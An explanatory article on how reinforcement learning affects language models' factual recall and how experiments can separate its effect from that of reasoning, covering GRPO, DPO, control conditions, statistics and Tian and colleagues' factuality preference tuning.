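# Does reinforcement learning on factual questions improve factual accuracy, and how is its effect separated from that of reasoning?

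## Background: factual questions, reinforcement learning and reasoning

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in the process it learns facts such as dates, birthplaces and who wrote which book. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many current models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Reinforcement learning and reasoning can each raise accuracy on factual questions. Most systems combine them, so a higher score alone does not show which one produced it.

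*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this question as an example: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model names another band, is then trained by reinforcement learning on ten thousand other trivia questions, none of them about Oasis or the Boardwalk, and afterwards gives the right answer. The training questions cannot have supplied the fact. The model may have learned to reason before answering, for instance by going through bands and venues, or it may have learned to produce immediately a fact it had already stored. There could also be other explanations, such as a lucky guess.

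### Stored facts and recalled facts

Parametric knowledge means the facts stored in a model's weights, the numerical values set during training, as opposed to facts the model looks up. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested open models on clues from the quiz show Jeopardy! and found broad general knowledge in a 9-gigabyte model file, roughly 8,000 times smaller than the model's training text. Size predicted accuracy only loosely among the five models compared. Phi-3-14B did worse than much smaller models, apparently because its training text favoured reasoning and code over trivia, so a model can be good at reasoning and still store relatively few facts.

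A closed-book question tests the knowledge stored in a model directly, because the model gets only the question, without a search tool or documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) measured how much a document helps nanochat, a family of small open models. On one set of questions, the models were on average 1.9 to 2.4 times as accurate when given a passage containing the answer as they were closed-book, and the smallest models gained the most.

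When a model misses a closed-book question, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Calderon and colleagues call these cases empty shelves and lost keys. Encoding means having a fact in the weights, and recall means producing it when asked. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues define both by the model's behaviour. They draw eight answers to each question and compute the share that is correct, excluding answers the grader cannot settle. A model *encodes* a fact if this share exceeds one half on at least one task that recreates the setting in which the model probably met the fact, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if the share exceeds one half on each of four ordinary questions, which vary in phrasing and direction (where did Oasis first play, and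 who first played at the Boardwalk).

The two standards differ deliberately, because one correct answer is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas a model that can use the fact should also answer correctly when the question is rephrased. Calderon and colleagues also keep reasoning off in the encoding test, because a model could otherwise infer or guess a fact that it had not stored. Developers need a larger model or more pre-training text to fix an encoding failure, but later training or reasoning may recover a fact that the model has stored and fails to recall.

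### One answer or many

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated tries can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. At 1.0, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

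Suppose the model gives Oasis a probability of 5% and a wrong band 30%. Greedy decoding will then miss, however often anyone asks, while sampling will produce Oasis about one time in twenty. Researchers measure this wider reach with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

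$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A correct answer with a 5% chance of being sampled has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in *k* = 32 independent samples. A model can therefore be likely to produce a fact when sampled repeatedly, yet never include it in its greedy answer.

Pass@k can underestimate or overestimate what a model has stored. An answer with a probability of one in 200 will be absent from 128 samples about half the time, so *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning with reasoning switched off, does not treat 128 misses as proof that a fact is missing. However, a model that guesses blindly among fifty plausible years will almost certainly give the right one at least once in 256 tries.

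### The questions

Four benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, recur throughout this research. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) ran six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on all of them, and its scores before any further training give a sense of scale:

- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, mostly about names, dates, places and titles, and the six models answered between 52% and 75% correctly.
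- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into a search engine, with more varied wording and answers, and the range was 25% to 45%.
- PopQA reaches into the "long tail" of little-known people, places and works, where the models managed 18% to 32%.
- SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI built to be hard, and no model in the group got beyond 6%.

OpenAI made SimpleQA because older question sets had become too easy for leading models, and more recent figures support this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares three of the company's large models before their final training. Their scores are close together on TriviaQA (82.8%, 83.3% and 85.6%) but range more widely on SimpleQA Verified (30.1%, 28.3% and 55.2%). Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced SimpleQA Verified by cutting the original SimpleQA to 1,000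 questions, removing near-duplicates and correcting faulty answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a score of 72.1% on it for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, scores are low partly because the question-writers looked for questions that were difficult for GPT-4.

Few of these questions require reasoning. One asks how many games a particular basketball player appeared in for his college in a single season. Haas and colleagues labeled their set with a classifier, which marked 3.7% of the questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as having more than one step.

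Scores also depend on how researchers pose and grade the questions. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scores 74.7% on TriviaQA in *Beyond Math and Code* but 63.5% in the tests by Yang and colleagues. That 11-point gap is large enough to hide a training effect or be mistaken for one, so a before-and-after comparison is informative only if the set-up stays the same.

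### From imitation to reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the exact text of a target answer to a given question. Pre-training uses the same objective, called maximum likelihood. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a more accurate model can score worse on this objective. Its example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it scores very badly if the training text contains any other wording. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, is likely to score much better.

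Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a number for answer *y* to question *x*. In the simplest factual set-up it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the wording, so the offhand reply about Paris earns full marks (provided that the grader accepts it). Tian and colleagues give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

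Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training questions and the model's own answers to them. The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Without a penalty, training can push a model towards answers that score well only because of a quirk in the reward.

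The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift, and its value can be very low in factual training. Yang and colleagues use 0.001. At that value, an answer whose probability has grown a thousandfold incurs a penalty of about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct, so the penalty does little to stop a rare answer from becoming the usual one. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) observes that many implementations omit the penalty.

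The formula averages over answers that the model itself produces, so this training is called on-policy, where the "policy" is the model that generates the answers. SFT on reference answers is off-policy because the text comes from another source. In practice, the sampled answers, called rollouts, come from a slightly older copy of the model, and the algorithm reweights them to account for the difference, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. Other methods use parts of this scheme. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a better and a worse response.

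On-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward never shows the model the correct answer. If none of the model's rollouts for a training question contain the right answer, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

### Scoring answers against each other

Most of the experiments on factual recall use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Part I* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematics in 2024. DeepSeek still used it in 2026 to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. For each question GRPO samples a group of rollouts and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

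$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Take five rollouts, the group size that Yang and colleagues use, and let one be correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the correct answer and 0.04 for each of the others. They average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

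| Correct answers out of five | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

These figures divide the sum of the squared distances by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Software that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.79 and −0.45 in the worked example. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal on that pass.

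The algorithm then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, within a limit on the size of each update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions on which the group is nearly unanimous. On factual questions, the algorithm therefore reinforces a lone correct answer four times as strongly as a correct answer in a group with only one miss.

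Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces it during training. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, about 95% of its groups of five rollouts will contain no correct answer. Yang and colleagues go through their training questions eight times, which gives forty rollouts per question. If the probability stays at 1% throughout, the chance of at least one correct answer is about one in three.

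### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning might help even with a one-step question. The model predicts its answer from the text so far, including its own reasoning, so writing a few related facts may make that text more like the context in which it first encountered the answer. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where further effort can bring up something a person already knows.

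Developers often combine reasoning and reinforcement learning in the same model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as part of the standard process for finishing a model. The earlier DeepSeek-V4 models have three settings, one without reasoning and two with different amounts of it. DeepSeek trained specialist models for these settings under separate reinforcement learning configurations. Changing the setting on such a model changes how much it writes before answering, but the settings also differ in how they were trained.

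The effects of reinforcement learning and reasoning are also hard to separate within training. In standard GRPO with a reward for the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A rollout without reasoning contains only the answer, but when the model reasons first, a correct answer also reinforces the whole reasoning trace, including any false starts. If accuracy then rises, the model may be writing more useful traces, or it may have become more likely to give the right answer regardless of the trace.

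## How an experiment separates training from reasoning

The basic experiment tests one model four times: before and after reinforcement learning, each time with reasoning off and with reasoning on. The test questions, the grader and the decoding rule stay the same. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | *A* = 40% | *B* = 52% |
| After training | *C* = 49% | *D* = 60% |

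The four scores give three effects, in percentage points:

$$\text{training effect with reasoning off}=C-A=9$$

$$\text{reasoning effect before training}=B-A=12$$

$$\text{interaction}=(D-B)-(C-A)=8-9=-1$$

The interaction is what training adds when the model reasons, minus what it adds when the model answers immediately. It is positive if training and reasoning together add more than the sum of their separate effects, for example because the model has learned to write more useful reasoning traces, and negative if the two overlap, perhaps because both recover the same facts. The three effects add up to the total difference between *A* and *D*, here 9 + 12 − 1 = 20 points.

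If a developer reports only *A* (40%, for an untrained model that answers directly) and *D* (60%, for a trained model that reasons), readers need *B* and *C* to tell how much of the 20-point gain came from training and how much from reasoning. Without them, a reader interested in reinforcement learning might credit all 20 points to training, although training alone added 9, and a reader interested in reasoning might credit them all to reasoning, although reasoning alone added 12. The two reported scores would also fit a model with *B* = 59% and *C* = 41%, where reasoning accounts for nearly all of the gain, or one with *B* = 41% and *C* = 59%, where training does.

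Published studies often test three of the four combinations of training (before or after) and reasoning (on or off). Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. Before training, it scored 45.2% with reasoning off and 60.1% with reasoning on. After training, it scored 70.0% with reasoning on, a gain of 9.9 points. They give no score for the trained model with reasoning off. If that score were still 45.2%, the whole gain would depend on reasoning, whereas if it were 55.1%, training would have helped direct answers just as much. Yang and colleagues tested their trained models without reasoning, but not with it. Results from one study cannot fill the gap in the other because the two used different models, prompts and graders.

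The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. In the invented table, adding the two separate effects to *A* predicts 61% for *D*, whereas multiplying *A* by the two relative gains (49/40 and 52/40) predicts about 64%. A result of 62% would be a positive interaction in percentage points but a negative one in relative terms. Some of the main studies report relative gains, so it helps to check which scale a claim uses.

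### Six cells

Four cells are enough if training takes place in a single mode. In practice, a developer can train a model with reasoning off or on and then test it in either mode. This gives six cells, again with invented scores:

| Mode during training | Tested with reasoning off | Tested with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 52% |
| Reasoning off | 54% | 57% |
| Reasoning on | 49% | 60% |

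The model trained with reasoning enabled scores 49% when it has to answer directly, 9 points above the untrained model. In this example, some of what it learned carries over to answers given without a reasoning trace. If the score had stayed at 40%, the benefit of training would have depended on the traces.

The model trained with reasoning off gains 14 points on direct answers but only 5 when it reasons, so the interaction is −9 points. When it reasons, the trained model scores 17 points above the untrained model's direct answers. Because the effects of training and reasoning overlap so much, the share of this gain credited to each depends on which is counted first. Counting training first gives 14 points to training and 3 to reasoning, while counting reasoning first gives 12 to reasoning and 5 to training. Neither split is more correct, so a study should report the interaction separately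 instead of including it in one of the two effects.

A common shortcut is to train one model without reasoning and another with it, then test each the same way it was trained. In the table, this compares 54% with 60%. The comparison helps someone choose between two finished systems, but it doesn't show how much of the 6-point difference comes from reasoning during training and how much from reasoning during testing.

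For example, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models to read a mathematics problem with five candidate solutions from a larger model and return one final answer. In the main version, the small model reasons before answering. A "No Think" version, trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems, answers directly. With 3-billion-parameter models, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was 55.2% with reasoning and 53.9% without. Taking the most common candidate answer gave 49.7%, so most of the improvement remained without reasoning.

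However, the model in the reasoning version had almost stopped reasoning. Its responses became much shorter early in training, and it often just repeated the placeholder words that marked where its reasoning should go. The small difference between the versions is therefore weak evidence of what real reasoning would have added. Researchers need to check that the model reasons when it is supposed to, for instance by reporting the length of its reasoning traces and reading a sample of them. Ma and Hewitt did report trace lengths, which grew from an average of 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA during training.

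### Switching reasoning off

Experimenters can switch reasoning off in several ways, each of which leaves a different factor uncontrolled. Yang and colleagues used answer-only rollouts, prompting the model in both training and testing to give a single entity as concisely as possible. These rollouts contain no reasoning trace, so better traces cannot explain the gain. But they measured the untrained model's score with reasoning using another prompt, which asked for step-by-step recall and warned against answering too early. The two modes therefore differ in prompt wording as well as in reasoning.

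Ma and Hewitt studied models that reason by default. To get direct answers, they changed the prompt format so that the models produced an empty reasoning section. This keeps the question the same, but such empty sections may have been rare in training. A low score could then reflect the unfamiliar format as well as the lack of reasoning.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used hybrid models, which are trained to answer with or without reasoning and to switch modes when given a control token or instruction. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in results must arise while the model is answering. However, the model may still be better practised in one mode than the other.

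A model can also reason within an answer that is supposed to be direct. This seems to have happened in some of Ma and Hewitt's tests on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 80.9% with reasoning to 25.9% with an empty reasoning section, as expected on problems that take several steps. Olmo-3-7B-Think's score fell only from 85.8% to 71.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not fall (64.9% with reasoning, 65.5% without). These two models probably did their working in the visible answer. The prompt asked for a final answer in a box but did not rule out text before it, and neither did the prompt for factual questions. A strict limit on the length of the whole response would prevent such reasoning, although the limit must leave room for long names and titles.

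### More computation or more attempts

A model that writes a reasoning trace does more computation before it answers, and the extra computation might help regardless of what the trace says. Gekhman and colleagues test this by replacing the trace with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and having the model generate its answer again. If the model still does better than it does with reasoning off, the improvement cannot come from the meaning of the trace.

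It could still come from a preference for the reasoning mode, for example if the model saw more training examples in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues therefore add a condition in which the phrase appears only once. This makes it possible to divide the benefit of reasoning into steps:

- The change from reasoning off to one short filler measures the preference for a mode.
- The change from one short filler to filler of full length measures the extra computation.
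- The change from full-length filler to the real trace measures what the content of the trace adds.

In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, extra computation accounted for only part of the benefit. An experiment on training would ideally run the filler conditions both before and after reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that developers can train a model to use filler, so reinforcement learning with reasoning on might teach a model to exploit the extra tokens without improving the content of its traces.

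Majority voting tests whether extra attempts alone could explain the gain. The experimenter samples many direct answers from the untrained model and returns the most common one. If voting matched the trained model, a developer could get the same result without training by using more compute to answer each question. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and found only a marginal gain. In the earlier example, with Oasis at 5% and a wrong band at 30%, taking more samples only makes it more certain that the vote will return the wrong band.

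### Exposure to the questions

Reinforcement learning also exposes the model to thousands of questions in the style of the test, which might help even without a reward. The usual control is SFT on the same questions with their reference answers. Yang and colleagues add RFT, which does not penalize wrong answers, and DPO, which penalizes wrong answers from a fixed set collected before training. If reinforcement learning beats all three, exposure is unlikely to explain the gain, and the comparison gives some idea of which difference between the methods matters.

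Experiments on models that reason need a further version of this control. Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the untrained model on 40,000 of its own traces in which it had reached the right answer. This control uses the same kind of questions and traces as reinforcement learning, but the traces do not change as training proceeds.

A supervised baseline can be too weak to be informative. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the model on bare answers, with a stock phrase in place of the reasoning. It then answered only about 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model with an empty reasoning section. Because this fine-tuning damaged the model, a higher score from reinforcement learning does little to rule out a benefit from exposure to the training data.

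A test question may also ask for a fact that the model learned directly in training, where it was worded differently. Yang and colleagues removed such questions by comparing the underlying facts as well as the text.

### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning could also raise scores for reasons unrelated to the correctness of the rewarded answers. It gives the model practice with the answer format and can make already common behaviour more common. A random-reward control uses the same questions, algorithm and number of updates, but assigns rewards at random. A format-only control rewards any response in the required form, right or wrong. Any gain under these controls cannot be due to feedback about correct answers.

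The best-known example comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with several rewards and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
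| Random, with a 50% chance of reward | +21.4 |
| Any response containing a boxed answer | +13.8 |

Without the random-reward arm, the 29-point gain would have looked like the result of learning from correct answers. Random and incorrect rewards usually failed to improve other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse.

Random rewards can change a model's behaviour even though the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never restrains its increases. Random updates in both directions therefore tend to favour tokens that were already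 likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one habit that was already likely was reasoning by writing Python code, without running it. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

Other researchers have disputed both the size and the cause of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. In several cases, the untrained model, when properly evaluated, outscored the trained one. Fixing the prompt, the sampling settings or the way software extracts the answer could produce some of the apparent gains without training. Factual experiments should therefore evaluate the untrained cells as carefully as the trained ones.

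Wu and colleagues argue that the test problems had leaked into the model's pre-training text. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer benchmark. They then generated fresh arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, and on these the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this account and traces the retrieval of memorized answers to particular layers of the model.

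Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that leakage does not explain all the gains from random rewards, because they also found gains in Llama models and in the reasoning model QwQ. They argue that clipping makes a model's output less varied and more confident but does not itself provide a useful learning signal. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. The cause of the gains remains unsettled, but a random-reward control is worth including whatever the cause.

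The random-reward control is particularly relevant to factual recall because closed-book tests are meant to measure retrieval, while retrieving a memorized solution is a flaw in a mathematics test. Random rewards might therefore improve factual scores too. If the clipping explanation is right, they should mostly strengthen answers that are already likely, and would rarely lift an answer with a 5% probability above one with a 30% probability.

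Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT, RFT and DPO, but not with a random reward. When they repeated the training with a stricter reward, exact match, most of the gain disappeared. This suggests that training on the questions with the same algorithm is not enough by itself to produce the gain. The evidence is weaker than a random-reward run would provide, because exact match marks every answer wrong in more groups of sampled answers, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

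### Graders and chance

If the same language model provides the rewards and grades the test, training may produce answers that only this grader accepts as correct. A second grader, or people grading a sample of the answers, can detect this.

The four or six cells use the same test questions, so the significance test should be a paired one. Ma and Hewitt and Qi and colleagues both use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. Let *g* be the number of questions that only the trained model answers correctly, and *l* the number that only the untrained model does. The test statistic is

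$$\chi^2=\frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Take 1,000 questions and a gain of two percentage points (invented figures). If training fixes 60 questions and breaks 40, the statistic is 400/100 = 4, which is just significant. If it fixes 160 and breaks 140, the gain is the same but the statistic is 400/300 = 1.3, which chance could easily produce. The interaction involves four scores, so it needs a different calculation. One option is to compute *D* − *B* − *C* + *A* for each question, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then to test whether the average differs from zero.

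Small benchmarks can also make averages unstable. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks used by Qi and colleagues, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 points higher with reasoning when it had five candidates to combine, but 0.4 points lower when it had ten.

A significant result on McNemar's test shows that one particular trained model beats the untrained one. Another training run with a different random seed would sample different rollouts, reinforce different answers and end with different weights. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the training with several seeds to show that the method reliably produces a better model.

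### What is hard to match

Ideally, the reasoning and direct-answer arms would differ only in whether reasoning is on during training. This isn't fully possible, because a rollout with a reasoning trace is much longer. Suppose that a direct answer takes 5 tokens and a reasoned one takes 100. With five rollouts per question in both arms, the reasoning arm generates 20 times as much text. To match that amount, the direct arm would need 100 rollouts per question, but the extra rollouts would also let it learn from rarer answers. An answer with a 1% chance of being sampled, which five rollouts usually miss, appears at least once in 100 rollouts 63% of the time. A careful study could run the direct arm with both five and 100 rollouts per question and report both results.

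The size of the updates is also hard to equalize. The version of GRPO that Qi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so in the example above, each answer token counts one twentieth as much in a reasoned rollout as in a direct one. The version that Chen and colleagues describe does not divide by length. Two studies that both use GRPO may therefore train the answer itself with very different strength.

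Different sampling settings can confound a comparison of reasoning on and off, even when no training is involved. Gekhman and colleagues used the same settings in both modes for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but for the open model Qwen3-32B they followed the developer's recommendations, which differ between modes. With reasoning on, the model samples from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. With reasoning off, the cut-off is 80%. The lower cut-off excludes more unlikely tokens, and a rare correct answer may begin with one of them. Some of the difference in pass@k for Qwen3-32B could therefore come from the sampling settings.

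## Tian et al. and preference tuning for long factual answers

In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that developers can train a language model directly for factual accuracy without asking people to label its answers. Their models wrote short biographies and answered open-ended medical questions from knowledge stored in their weights, and none produced a reasoning trace. The study therefore measures the effect of training only when models answer without reasoning, and it doesn't test trained or untrained models with reasoning.

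A paragraph-long answer is harder to grade than a short one, such as the name of a band, because it may contain a dozen or more claims, some right and some wrong. In earlier work by Min and colleagues, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Tian and colleagues needed scores for more than 8,000 answers, so they automated the checking.

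### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The method has five steps:

1. A model answers each prompt several times at temperature 1.0 (ten times for a person, six for a medical question).
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, which state one fact each, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. A scorer rates every claim, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.
4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ties drop out.
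5. Supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, good and bad, comes first, and DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

Ten answers per person make 45 possible pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give up to 13,320 pairs. The 900 medical training questions have 15 pairs each, for up to 13,500.

Tian and colleagues compared two scorers. One was FactScore, developed by Min and colleagues, which uses a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking to test whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each claim in an answer. The answer's score is the share of its claims that pass. The preference-tuned model is never given the article, in training or in testing.

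The confidence-based scorer needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. Software groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 14 of the 20 answers are "cello", the score is 0.7. The method relies on calibration, meaning that a model tends to be right more often on questions it answers consistently.

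However, the scorer never checks whether the largest group agrees with the original claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim scores 1.0. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. The confidence score therefore favours answers about subjects on which the model is consistent, whether or not those answers are correct.

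### The DPO loss

For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer $y$, divided by the probability that the starting model gives to it. The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The coefficient β scales the difference between them, called the margin, and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

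Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the margin is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, σ rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of each update depends on σ(−*z*), where *z* is the scaled margin. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence on training.

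The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls more. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the model has become more likely to state the facts in the preferred answer.

The loss comes from the reinforcement learning objective given earlier, maximizing reward minus a KL penalty. At the optimum, the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log\rho(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, which leaves the DPO loss.

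Tian and colleagues call their method preference-based reinforcement learning because it optimizes the same objective. But *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the algorithm they use, describes it as training "without reinforcement learning", and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call it offline reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

Unlike GRPO, DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so if the model starts to make a new kind of error during training, no pair will penalize it. Tian and colleagues also report that Llama-1-7B wrote the answers in their datasets, so the data were off-policy from the start when they trained Llama-2. Each pair records only which answer scored higher, so a pair with scores of 90% and 50% counts the same as one with scores of 71% and 70%.

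### Fewer errors per answer

Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2. For biographies, they trained on 296 people and tested on 59 others. For medical answers, they trained on 150 conditions and tested on 50 others. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, as FactScore counted them. "SFT" is the model after supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, and Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own chat model.

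| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Accuracy | Medical: correct / incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT | 13.78 / 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 / 6.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama-1, DPO with FactScore | 14.81 / 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 / 4.50 | 70.7% |
| Llama-1, DPO with confidence | 10.59 / 2.94 | 78.3% | 12.31 / 6.88 | 64.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
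| Llama-2, SFT | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2, DPO with FactScore | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama-2, DPO with confidence | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

The headline result is a cut in the error rate of 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers. It compares the FactScore-tuned Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat:

$$\frac{(1-0.748)-(1-0.895)}{1-0.748}=\frac{0.252-0.105}{0.252}\approx 58\%$$

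$$\frac{(1-0.636)-(1-0.783)}{1-0.636}=\frac{0.364-0.217}{0.364}\approx 40\%$$

The comparison with Llama-2-Chat does not isolate the effect of factual preferences, because Llama-2-Chat is a different model that Meta had trained on human preferences. The SFT model is a better baseline because it had already been trained on the same prompts and sampled answers. Compared with the SFT model, the error rate fell by 65% on biographies and 41% on medical answers. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, accuracy rose less, from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical answers, which cut the error rate by 33% and 13%.

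Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the test, so they also paid people to compare a sample of Llama-1's answers with Wikipedia. These raters judged 58.2% of facts in the biographies correct before preference tuning and 84.6% after it, a gain of 26 points, close to FactScore's 25 on this check. In the medical answers, the share they judged correct rose by 18 points (from 66.2% to 83.8%), whereas FactScore's figure rose by 27. The raters therefore confirmed the improvement in both domains, but FactScore overstated it for the medical answers.

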